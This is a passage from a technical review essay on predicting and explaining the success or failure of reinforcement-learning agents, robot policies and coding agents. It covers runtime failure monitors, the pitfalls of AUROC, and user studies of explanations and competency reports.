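where r is the reward just received and s′ is the current state. The toolkit divides the result by the range of rewards in the task. Suppose the only reward is 1 for a delivery, γ is 1, and a gust cuts the drone's estimate from 0.8 to 0.3. The incongruity is then −0.5. If the estimates are accurate, positive and negative values average out to zero, so a long run of negative values suggests that conditions are worse than in training. But an estimate that is wrong and steady produces no incongruity until the end. If the drone's estimate stays at 0.9 all the way to the wrong address, the measure stays near zero until the reward fails to arrive.

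Two of the other formulas can mislead. For policies without Q-values, riskiness is 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest action probabilities. If the drone can avoid a wall equally well by climbing or braking, but would crash if it accelerated, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The formula then gives −1, the lowest possible riskiness, despite the danger of accelerating. The published formula for stochasticity peaks when the predicted returns are spread evenly over their whole range. If half of all flights earn the highest possible return and half the lowest, the formula gives −1, the same value as for a certain outcome.

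### Three agents

Sequeira and Gervasio applied the measures to 1,000 traces from each of three agents. One controls Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and earned consistently high rewards. Another plays Breakout and scored 110 on average, with a standard deviation of 143. The third commands troops in a StarCraft II battle and has to destroy an enemy building. It succeeded in 36% of its battles, lost all its troops in 25%, and ran out of time in the rest. Only Hopper's training algorithm supplied the data for all seven measures. The StarCraft agent has five of them. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) had already applied those five to the same kind of battle.

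The Hopper agent's average confidence was −0.8, whereas the StarCraft agent's was about 0. Ranking the agents by confidence would therefore put the StarCraft agent, which usually failed, above the Hopper agent, which performed very well. The comparison is loose, because Hopper's actions are continuous and its confidence is calculated with a different formula. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute Hopper's low confidence to the task, in which the exact action often matters little. The training algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, probably contributed too, since it rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. Confidence was more informative within a run. For the foot joint, it rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect.

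To look for patterns across whole runs, the researchers averaged each measure over each Breakout trace (one life in the game) and grouped similar traces with a clustering algorithm. The best number of clusters by a standard criterion was 14, but they chose five for illustration.

| Traces | Lives left | Score (standard deviation) | Steps (standard deviation) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
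| 451 | 3.5 | 12 (13) | 248 (238) | Little progress early in the game |
| 226 | 3.7 | 318 (29) | 2,879 (1,131) | Good progress early in the game |
| 70 | 1.0 | 359 (0) | 740 (0) | The ball destroyed the wall from above |
| 190 | 0.3 | 29 (15) | 332 (181) | The agent missed the last few bricks |
| 63 | 2.0 | 37 (0) | 166 (0) | The agent lost the ball on the right-hand side |

The clusters differ greatly in score even though the algorithm did not use the scores, so the measures evidently contain some information about performance. However, score and length do not vary within one cluster of 70 traces or within another of 63. The traces in each of these clusters look like repeats of the same sequence of play, which almost any measure would group together. The averages also cover each trace to its end, so they describe outcomes that have already happened. A higher average value did not always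 mean a higher score. The cluster that scored 29 had the lowest average value because few bricks remained, leaving little reward to win.

For StarCraft, the researchers asked which features of the battle drive each measure. They described every step with 529 features, such as the health of each army. They then trained a separate model to predict each measure from these features and calculated Shapley values for its predictions. The most important features for the value estimate included the distance to the enemy building and the health of both armies. The models predicted most measures well, but not goal conduciveness or incongruity, so the researchers left those two out. The models may be less accurate than they appear, because the test steps were chosen at random from the same battles as the training steps, and neighbouring steps in a battle are very similar.

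The analysis can also explain a single moment in a battle. The agent was usually confident about how to use its aircraft, but in one battle its confidence dropped suddenly at about step 85. The Shapley values and the replay showed that the aircraft had turned away from the enemy building just as the ground troops were attacking enemy infantry. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that keeping the ground troops out of such fights might help. This hypothesis is useful to an engineer, but they did not test it by changing the agent and counting its victories.

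Nor did they test whether any of the seven measures predicts success on new runs. The StarCraft traces would be good material for such a test, since they contain hundreds of successes and failures. One could average each measure over the first 20 steps of a battle, fit a forecast on half the battles, and score it on the other half. They hope to use the measures to alert operators while an agent is at work, and an operator would need those results to know which alerts to take seriously. (Their 2020 study with people, which used an earlier version of the measures, concerned how well viewers understood agents.)

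### Decisive and wrong

Confidence in this sense is decisiveness. The formula contains only the policy's action probabilities, so it takes the same value whether the favoured action leads to the target or into a wall. Each combination of decisiveness and success is possible:

| Drone | Confidence | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a clear route | 1 | 100% |
| Always flies into a gap that builders have just closed | 1 | 0% |
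| Chooses at random between two equally safe routes | −1 | 100% |
| Chooses at random between two closed gaps | −1 | 0% |

Decisiveness may still correlate with success in practice. Training strengthens actions that have led to reward, so a policy may be more decisive in situations it was trained on than in others. But a network won't necessarily spread its probabilities evenly over actions in unfamiliar situations, and the CoinRun agents ran past the moved coin without hesitation.

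*SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, directly tested how well entropy separates failed runs from successful ones on robot arms. It used vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. One of them, OpenVLA, outputs each movement as a string of tokens with a probability for each, so an engineer can compute its entropy as for any policy. On tasks that were new to the detectors, *SAFE* reports an AUROC of 0.50 for the average entropy and 0.53 for the maximum, both close to guessing. For another model, π0-FAST, the figures were 0.59 and 0.63. These policies learned from demonstrations, not rewards, so the result may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

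### Explanations that state a probability

A value estimate means little to someone who does not know the reward function. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, give the example of a robot that justifies going left by a Q-value of −0.181. A 73.6% probability of reaching the goal would be much easier to understand. Cruz and colleagues compare three ways to calculate such probabilities:

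- The memory-based method keeps a record of each training episode. For every action in every state, it divides the number of times the action occurred in a successful episode by the total number of times it occurred.
- The learning-based method trains a separate estimate of the probability alongside the Q-values, so it does not have to store whole episodes.
- The introspection-based method converts the Q-values themselves into probabilities with a logarithmic formula, and needs no extra memory.

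Cruz and colleagues tested these methods on two simulated navigation tasks and a task of sorting objects by sight. Using the memory-based figures as the standard, they found that the other methods gave similar figures. The other methods use fewer resources, so they are reasonable substitutes for the memory-based counts, but this result doesn't show that the counts accurately forecast new runs. The counts cover all of training, including early episodes when the agent still performed poorly. If the drone succeeds in 20% of its first 500 flights through the gap and 90% of the next 500, the count gives 55%, although the current policy succeeds 90% of the time.

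Converting a Q-value into a probability of success requires extra assumptions about how delay and failure contribute to the estimate. Suppose the only reward is 1 for arriving and γ is 0.9. A route that certainly arrives after seven steps has a Q-value of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A route that arrives after two steps with 59% probability has a Q-value of 0.59 × 0.9², which is also about 0.48. A formula that uses only the Q-value would therefore give both routes the same probability of success.

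A policy may also choose an action for reasons other than its probability of success. If a customer asks why the delivery drone took the risky gap, with a 90% chance of success, instead of the safe detour, with a 100% chance, comparing these forecasts makes the decision look like a mistake. The forecasts are accurate, but explaining the choice also requires the rewards.

Engineers can use value estimates to predict failure during a run, but discounting can cause false alarms. If the only reward is an undiscounted 1 for success, an accurate value estimate equals the probability of success. With discounting, the value also depends on how long success will take. At γ = 0.99, a drone that is certain to arrive in 40 steps has a value of 0.67, so an alarm set to go off below 0.7 would sound at take-off on every flight longer than about 35 steps. An engineer can avoid this by training a separate,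 undiscounted estimate of success.

Policies that learn by imitation have no value function. In 2023, Gokmen and colleagues trained a value estimate jointly with such a policy and used the estimate to predict failures. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that this requires examples of failed runs. A value estimate may also be unreliable outside the conditions it was trained in. The CoinRun agent's estimate was high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, so it would not have shown that the agent had missed one.

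### Alarms during a run

Most of the recent work on runtime failure predictors concerns robot arms whose policies imitate human demonstrations. At each step, a monitor calculates a failure score from the robot's observations, its planned actions, or its policy's internal activations, and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

Conformal prediction is a common way to set the threshold from a set of successful runs. Suppose an engineer records the highest score in each of 19 successful flights and sets the threshold at the highest of those 19 numbers. If a twentieth successful flight is made under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore 1 in 20, which limits false alarms to 5% of successful flights. More elaborate versions vary the threshold during the run, since scores often rise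 as a task goes on.

This guarantee holds even if the score is unrelated to failure. If the scores were random numbers, the monitor would still give false alarms on only 5% of successful flights, but it would also catch only about 5% of the failures. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how many failures a monitor catches. Most studies report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that the monitor flags and the share of successes that it does not flag. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

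Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, a monitor trained only on successful runs. Their best score comes from a network trained to turn observations from those runs into random noise that follows a bell curve. A new observation is unusual, and gets a high score, if the network turns it into noise far from the centre of the curve. Taking the best of several scores in each setting gave an average balanced accuracy of about 76% on four simulated tasks and 74% on two real-robot tasks. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since nobody knows in advance which score will work best.

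FAIL-Detect's alarms generally came before a successful run would have ended. An earlier method called STAC, which checks whether a robot's successive plans agree with each other, usually raised its alarms after that point. FAIL-Detect is also much faster, at about 0.04 seconds per step compared with 1.45 for STAC. But when Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel that a real robot had to fold, thresholds set under the original conditions made some monitors flag almost every run, including the successful ones. Setting new thresholds helps, but requires successful runs under the new conditions.

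In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combine a score for unusual observations with a score for uncertain actions. For the first, they train a network to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The copy is accurate on observations like those in successful runs and inaccurate elsewhere, so its error shows how unusual an observation is. For the second, they sample many plans from the policy and calculate their entropy. Variance would be a worse measure, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right has widely differing plans even when each of them is good. Their monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when both scores are high over several recent steps.

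In three simulated tasks and two real ones, FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, ranging from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. Its correct alarms came on average 30% of the way through the time allowed. Action entropy alone reached 74%, so it can be useful for some policies, even though it did poorly with OpenVLA. Requiring both scores to be high prevents many false alarms. When Römer and colleagues let either score trigger an alarm, with the same kind of threshold, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successes.

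The threshold behind these headline figures is not one that the conformal guarantee covers. The table compares it with one that is covered.

| FIPER's threshold | Failures flagged | Successes left alone | Average time of correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the tests, no guarantee | 91% | 65% | 30% of the time limit |
| Guaranteed for unchanged conditions | 72% | 84% | 47% of the time limit |

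Suppose a robot fails in 10 runs out of 100. With the threshold in the top row, the monitor flags about 9 of the failures and 32 of the 90 successes, so only 22% of its alarms are correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm only pauses the robot, but a supervisor who has to walk over to the robot each time will soon ignore the alarms.

*SAFE* trains a small network, much like a probe, to convert the activations of a vision-language-action model's last layer into a failure score at each step. The network learns from successes and failures on several tasks. In simulation, the better of its two versions had an average AUROC of 0.81 on those tasks and 0.78 on new ones. The best alternative, which measured how close the activations were to those of earlier successes and failures, had 0.74 on the new tasks. The network adds less than a millisecond per step, whereas methods that sample ten plans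 at each step roughly double the time these large models need.

Adding up scores over a run can make a monitor look better than it is. Römer and colleagues found that a running total detects failures largely because failed runs last longer, which also makes the alarms late. The better version of SAFE's monitor uses a running total, but the other version does not and still has an AUROC of 0.77, so run length probably does not explain most of the result.

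Two studies disagree about which signals to monitor. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also uses internal activations, measuring how far they are from those on the model's training data, and checks whether successive plans agree. It needs no examples of failure. *ActProbe* (2026) argues that activations mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, which makes it hard for a small network to learn something that carries over to other tasks. Its monitor therefore uses only the robot's actions, so it also works on models whose internals are secret.

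These monitors often detect a failure promptly but don't predict it, which is too late to prevent, for example, a delivery drone from hitting a wall. FAIL-Detect's alarms tended to coincide with visible events, such as a part slipping from the gripper. An alarm at 30% of the time limit is late if the robot dropped the block at 10%. In the evaluation of SAFE, people marked when each run failed, and comparing the alarms with those times suggests that some alarms may come before the failure.

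All the policies in these experiments learned from demonstrations, and Römer and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. The methods should be fairly easy to transfer, since they need only observations, actions or activations. Reinforcement learning also removes the shortage of failed runs, because an agent that learns by trial and error fails thousands of times during training. However, most of those failures come from earlier, worse versions of the policy, which may fail differently from the final one.

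### Hard tasks and bad runs

A monitor can achieve a high AUROC by recognising which tasks are hard, even if it cannot tell which runs of a given task are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language-model agent attempts each of two programming tasks ten times, solving one of them nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the easier task a 10% chance of failure, and every run of the harder one 90%, has an AUROC of 0.90. It uses no information about what the agent is doing, and within either task it is no better than guessing.

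AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one. If w is the share of these pairs in which both runs come from the same agent on the same task, then

AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC for all other pairs).

In the example, both runs in 18 of the 100 pairs come from the same task, so w is 0.18. With thousands of tasks, w is close to zero. In the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared different tasks or different agents. The overall AUROC is therefore almost no evidence of whether a monitor can recognise a bad run. The table gives results for about 80,000 attempts at programming tasks.

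| Information available | AUROC, all runs | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only how often the agent fails at this task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor in the bottom row beats all the others on the usual measure, although it has no information about the current run. The predictors above it improve as the run goes on. The same improvement appears among runs that all last at least ten turns, so it is not just due to short runs dropping out. In another collection, made with a stronger model, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 even after 20 turns. Across 17 models, failures were generally easier to predict for weaker models. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest.

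The models' hidden states did not help much in predicting success. Linear probes trained on the hidden states of two open models during the first ten turns had an average within-task AUROC of 0.51 for both models. The probes themselves worked, since they could identify almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on. The hidden states therefore contained plenty of information about the task, but very little that a linear probe could use to tell a good run from a bad one. The data cannot rule out a weak signal, with an AUROC of up to about 0.55.

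Whether this matters depends on the decision. A predictor based on difficulty is well suited to choosing which tasks to attempt. With a limited computing budget, choosing tasks by their expected success per unit of compute solved 162 of them, compared with 53 for taking them in turn. Deciding whether to stop a run requires information about that particular run. Adding an early monitor to the method for choosing tasks did not increase the number solved. In simulations with artificial monitors, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 for a larger budget and about 0.93 for a smaller one. The real monitors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

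These agents write software and are very different from a drone's control policy, but the same calculation applies to both. The weather-based forecast for the delivery drone has an AUROC of 0.90 overall but only 0.5, no better than chance, among windy flights. A dispatcher can use it to decide when to keep the drone on the ground, but not to decide which windy flights to call back.

This problem could also affect the robot studies, but less. FAIL-Detect and FIPER report separate results for each task. However, FIPER's tests mix normal and altered conditions, so a monitor could do fairly well just by detecting that the blocks had changed size. Römer and colleagues checked for this and found that their scores were higher on average for failures under normal conditions than for successes under altered ones. Some of SAFE's simulated tests pool three new tasks, so differences in difficulty could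 help the monitor. Another simulator had only one new task for each robot, and the AUROC was still 0.85. This is good evidence that these models' activations contain some information about the run itself.

### Tracking a robot's assumptions

An alarm based on unusual activations does not show an operator what has gone wrong. Gautam, Crandall, Goodrich and their colleagues developed assumption-alignment tracking, which gives a probability of success and a likely reason. It builds on their idea that a robot should compare what happens with what its model predicts.

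The designers first list the assumptions that the robot's decision-making depends on, and write a small program to check each one during the run. For the drone, they might assume that the battery drains at a certain rate, that the map is up to date, and that a given thrust produces a given acceleration. The checks produce a list of ratings, which the robot compares with ratings from earlier runs with known outcomes. If 3 of the 10 most similar flights arrived, the estimated chance of success is 30%. If the battery check has an unusually low rating, the operator also knows to look at the battery.

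This method uses the same measurements to forecast and to explain, which few methods for judging competency do. But a broken assumption may be harmless, so the low battery rating points to a possible cause without proving it. An engineer could test this by fitting a fresh battery and seeing whether the drone arrives. The method also misses any assumption that nobody listed, and its probabilities are unreliable if no earlier run resembles the current one.

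The robots in this work mainly use decision-making algorithms that people designed, not policies from deep reinforcement learning. A planner's designers usually know its assumptions, but a trained network doesn't come with a list of them. An engineer could start one from the training conditions, such as the assumption that the wind stays within the range the simulator produced. She would still miss any assumption the network had learned by accident, such as that the coin is at the end of the level.

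## Experiments with people

A dispatcher may use an explanation or an alarm to guess where the drone will fly next, find a fault or decide whether to cancel a flight. Testing whether it helps her requires experiments with people, which are fairly rare. A survey by Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, as Towers, Du and colleagues report in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025).

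The experiments also differ in the tasks they give people, and doing well at one task doesn't imply doing well at another. For example, a dispatcher may know that the drone is about to enter the gap between two buildings but not whether it will come out the other side, or may know that nine flights in ten arrive but not which way they go.

### Predicting what the agent will do

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) divided 124 non-experts into four groups to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group had saliency maps, which mark what influences the agent's choices, one had bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, one had both, and one had neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. It is plausible that people needed to see both what influenced a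 choice and what the agent expected to gain from it.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested written explanations in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They trained a surrogate decision tree, took the chain of tests from the top of the tree to the chosen action, and asked a language model to turn it into an explanation. In their rescue game, an engineer robot clears rubble so that a medic robot can treat the victims underneath. The engineer may explore every room first or clear each pile of rubble as it finds it, and a single step can be consistent with both strategies. If the chain tests only whether rooms are still unexplored, the language model can infer that the robot is exploring.

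In the experiment, 29 participants predicted a robot's next action, read an explanation, and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the tree-based explanation as with none. For instance, if people were right half the time without an explanation, they would be right 80% of the time with the tree-based one. Explanations by a human expert did not differ significantly from the tree-based ones, but 29 people are too few to show that the two are equally good.

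The experiment also included two weaker explanations. In one, the language model received recorded examples of the robot's behaviour instead of the chain of tests, and in the other, participants read the chain itself in a fixed template. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with the tree-based explanation as with the first of these, and 18 times as high as with the second. These ratios imply that people predicted less accurately with either weaker explanation than with none. In the example above, accuracy would fall from 50% to about 22% and 18%. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to test this comparison, but it suggests that a misleading or unreadable explanation can make people's predictions worse.

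The robots followed hand-written rather than learned strategies, and the participants were university students. The chain of tests covers only the current decision. When GPT-4 replaced the participants, it usually predicted the next action well from the tree-based explanations. But for robots that cleared rubble as they found it, its accuracy fell to 40% when the robot was about to complete its current goal, because the chain gave little information about what came next.

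A person who knows a robot's whole route is closer to knowing the outcome. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked people to trace a robot's entire path through small grids after watching demonstrations. One robot, for example, had to deliver a package and weigh crossing mud against going around it. During practice, one group only traced paths, a second also explained its reasoning, and a third explained what was wrong with an incorrect path before tracing. Of the 39 participants, 30 returned about a day later for a second test.

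The experiment supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses. The abstract suggests that explaining and correcting errors improves retention, and the average scores are consistent with that, but the differences between groups are well within what chance could produce (p = 0.59 for the number of correct paths). With only 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also can't show how much the demonstrations helped, since every group watched them. Both robots always took the best available path, so nobody had to judge whether a robot would succeed.

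### Identifying the agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth was penalised for every step it survived, so it learned to lose a life quickly. Each of 100 participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and had to say which of the four goals it had. They did this four times for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

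| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Recordings of the agent playing worked best as explanations, but accuracy with them ranged from 69% for the agent that ate pills and ghosts to about 41% for the agent that ate dots, which participants often mistook for the pill-and-ghost eater. Accuracy with the reward forecasts was above chance mainly because of the agent that was trying to die. Only its forecasts included negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance.

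With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. SARFA had done well at picking out the pieces that experts considered important in the chess test by Puri and colleagues, but those experts already knew the aim was to find the best move. The Ms. Pac-Man participants had to infer the agent's aim from the highlighted regions, and a bright ghost could mean that the agent was hunting it, avoiding it or trying to run into it.

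The study had no group without explanations, and several participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing. Each person also answered only four questions per method, which is a small number for judging an individual. The overall differences between methods are large enough to hold despite these problems. However, they don't show whether people could forecast success. Someone who correctly says that an agent is trying to stay alive may not know how long it will survive. But for the agent that was trying to die, identifying the goal is enough to predict a poor score in the ordinary game.

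### Finding the cause of a failure

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked people to diagnose an agent that had already failed. The agent had learned to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a small simulated world. After training, the researchers removed, moved or blocked one object, which made the agent fail or waste time.

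The researchers trained an ordinary world model and a reverse one, which takes an action and the state it should lead to and generates the state that should have come before. When a user specifies the action they wanted, the reverse model generates a picture of the surroundings in which the agent would have chosen that action. For example, if a drone stopped at a usually open street because of a new crane, the picture would show the street without the crane, and the dispatcher could spot the difference.

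All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with the generated picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then picked one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without |
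|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference is significant in every row, and the group with the pictures took no longer to answer. This is strong evidence that an explanation can help people diagnose a fault, but these faults were well suited to the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfit the agents to one fixed layout, and every failure came from a change to that layout. The reverse model had learned the same layout, so its pictures tended to show what was missing. If a drone crashes because it turns too slowly in gusts it has often met, a picture of the expected surroundings may look the same as the real surroundings.

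The researchers also suggest that such explanations could help users rearrange the agent's surroundings to get the behaviour they want, but they did not test this. A participant who correctly reports that the stove has moved might predict that the agent will succeed once the stove is back in place, but the researchers did not ask for that prediction or run the agent again to check it.

### Opinions and results

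Many studies ask participants how well they understood an explanation or how much they trust the agent. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that such answers show people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it helps them do anything. It recommends measuring observable behaviour, such as whether people find a fault or work better with an agent.

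The Ms. Pac-Man experiment supports their argument. Participants said they understood the sentences stating the next action almost as well as the videos, although they were right 29% of the time with the former and 53% with the latter. The reward forecasts received the lowest ratings and came second in accuracy. Of the 400 answers based on saliency maps, people were confident or very confident about 188, and only 24% of those were correct. Confidence meant more with the videos, where accuracy was 60% for "very confident" answers and 31% for "unconfident" ones. Towers and colleagues find a similar gap between confidence and performance in two earlier experiments, one on choosing between agents and one on ranking what an agent finds rewarding. (Mark Towers is an author of both this study and the paper with Gyevnar.)

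In an independent study by Zhang's team, participants predicted the robot's behavior far better with tree-based explanations than with those built from recorded examples, but showed no significant preference for the tree-based ones. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit what the robot was doing but still liked it because it could have been true of another robot. Participants also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. They preferred the human expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, but didn't predict significantly better with them.

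Participants' opinions do sometimes agree with their results. In the coffee experiment, the people who saw the generated pictures diagnosed more faults, and also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. The increase in trust is a little worrying if they meant trust in the agent. Both groups watched the same videos, and the agents performed badly in all four scenarios, so the explanations would have made people trust a failing agent more. But they may have meant trust in the error reports, since one questionnaire item is about being wary of "the tool".

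Self-reports are still useful because an operator who finds a chart incomprehensible will probably ignore it, however accurate it is, and a questionnaire can reveal this before anyone installs the system. Gyevnar and Towers accept that self-reports and objective measures complement each other. An objective measure can also be wrong for the purpose. A company that wants to know whether its dispatchers will ground the right flights has to measure that, rather than how accurately they predict the policy's next action.

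### Judging and comparing agents

Judging how good an agent is comes closer to forecasting its success, and several experiments have tested whether summaries of behaviour help people do it. In the *HIGHLIGHTS* experiments, people who watched clips of moments where the choice of action mattered most were better at assessing Ms. Pac-Man agents than people who watched clips chosen by simpler methods. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber et al., 2021) added saliency maps to such clips. The choice of clips clearly affected how well people understood the agents, but the results for the saliency maps were mixed. Sequeira and Gervasio's 2020 study suggests that viewers need a varied selection of clips to recognise an agent's strengths and limitations and to see where it needs improvement.

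People can rank agents correctly without knowing whether any of them is good enough to use. The experiments by Huang and colleagues on critical states came closer to testing that judgment. People who saw the states where the choice of action was crucial, according to the policy, made better-informed decisions about whether to deploy it and when to take control from it. Explanations can evidently help people decide whether a policy is competent enough to use, but people can make that decision well without a good estimate of its success rate. For example, a dispatcher can be right to ground a drone without knowing whether it would have crashed one time in two or one in five.

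### Predicting success

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) asked participants directly whether an agent would succeed. The simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker replaced some of its actions with harmful ones. In half the scenarios, the agent had a safety mechanism against such attacks.

The study compared three explanations. The first gave two numbers for selected states, one estimating future reward and the other future penalties for breaking a safety rule. The second was a graph that grouped similar states and showed which actions led from one group to another, with their probabilities. The third, xSRL, combined this kind of graph with the two numbers. The study paired each explanation with each of three safety mechanisms, making nine conditions with 30 participants each.

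Participants had to say what the agent was likely to do in a high-risk state, why it chose its action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. The table gives the average accuracy over all three questions.

| Explanation | Agent without a safety mechanism | Agent with one |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with numbers | 60.4% | 77.4% |

These averages don't show how well people predicted success. An average of 70% could mean 95% on the success question and 57.5% on each of the others, or 40% on success and 85% on each of the others. Participants had also watched videos of the agent succeeding without an attack, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with a safety mechanism. Someone who remembered these videos could answer the success question without looking at the explanation. No group saw the videos without an explanation,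 so it's unclear how much this mattered.

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation was the most effective. For agents without a safety mechanism, it did no better than the graph alone. For agents with one, it led by 3.7 percentage points, or 10 more correct answers out of 270, which could easily be due to chance. Their breakdown by safety mechanism also gives an impossible figure of 40.2% for accuracy with the graph for one mechanism, since no number of correct answers out of 90 gives that percentage. A figure of 67.8%, or 61 out of 90, would fit the overall average.

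The same participants also judged which of two agents was safer, one with a safety mechanism or one without. On average, 84% chose correctly with the graph, 81% with the combined explanation and 70% with only the numbers. For one mechanism, only 12 of the 30 people who saw just the numbers picked the protected agent, although the researchers' tests had found that mechanism to be the safest of the three.

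Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing an explanation with an outcome forecast. An estimate of the future cost of breaking a safety rule resembles a forecast of failure, and the group that had only these estimates did worse than the group with the graph. But two of the three questions were about the agent's action and its reasons, where a graph of its behaviour has an obvious advantage. The estimates were also discounted, so they were not probabilities of failure. Telling people "this agent reaches the goal safely in 30% of runs" might have produced a very different result.

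### Acting on a competency report

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) gave people plain statements of that kind. Their 155 online participants had to get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, which ended the mission, and debris, which could throw the robot off course in automatic mode. They could steer the robot themselves, let it drive, or abort. They lost 5 bonus points for a failure, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each step they steered.

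Before some missions, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The rating came from 100 simulated runs for some participants and was random for others. Some participants had a robot that drove well, and others had one that made half its moves at random. Every participant also did some missions without reports.

The reports clearly affected how much participants delegated to the robot. The researchers measured delegation as the robot's moves minus the participant's, divided by the total, so a mission with 30 moves by the robot and 10 by the participant scores 0.5. Participants steered the robot themselves much more after a rating of "bad" or "very bad" than after a better one. They did the same when the ratings were random, so they evidently could not tell informative reports from random ones.

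Missions with informed reports ended in failure significantly less often than missions without reports. The researchers call this a moderate effect, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.22, although their other statistics imply about 0.15. Participants also aborted more often when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures were aborted missions. Aborting may be the right decision if the robot would otherwise have been lost, but the robot still doesn't reach its goal.

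It is also unclear whether people benefited from the information in the reports or just from the reminder to be careful. Comparing failures under informed and random reports would help show which, but Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of that analysis. In their statistical tests, they also treat about eight missions by the same person as if eight different people had done them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. As they describe the method, the simulations behind the informed reports used the good driving policy, so the reports would have been too optimistic for robots that made half their moves at random.

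The results for trust differed from those for delegation. Average trust was slightly higher with informed reports than without them. The abstract mentions "small increases", but the difference was not significant. How well the robot drove had a large effect on trust. Participants seem to have based their trust on what they saw the robot do, and their control of it on what it reported. The researchers suspect that the questionnaire partly explains this, because it asked about the robot's performance and not about its ability to assess itself.

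According to Conlon and colleagues, Israelsen's 2019 doctoral thesis found promising preliminary improvements in trust and performance when people supervised a system that reported its self-confidence. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* predicts that reports updated during the mission will reduce operators' workload and help them decide when to rely on a robot, and it lists an experiment with people as a next step.

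These results are hard to compare with those for explanations because the experiments measured different things. In the coffee experiment, explanations increased trust and improved diagnosis, but participants had no control to hand over. In the robot experiment, reports changed who drove, but participants were not asked why the robot failed. The grid robot also followed a policy calculated from a known map, not one learned by a neural network.

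None of these experiments gives explanations to one group and outcome forecasts to another, then scores both groups' predictions of success, though such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Four groups of dispatchers could receive the same weather report for each of 50 flights. One group would get nothing more, one would also get an explanation of the policy, one a forecast from simulation, and one both. Each dispatcher would state a probability that the parcel will arrive, and the researchers would compare the groups' Brier scores. The forecast group would probably do best in familiar weather, since its members could repeat the forecast. The researchers could then include flights in snow that the simulator did not model, to test whether dispatchers who also had an explanation were better at noticing when to stop relying on the forecast.
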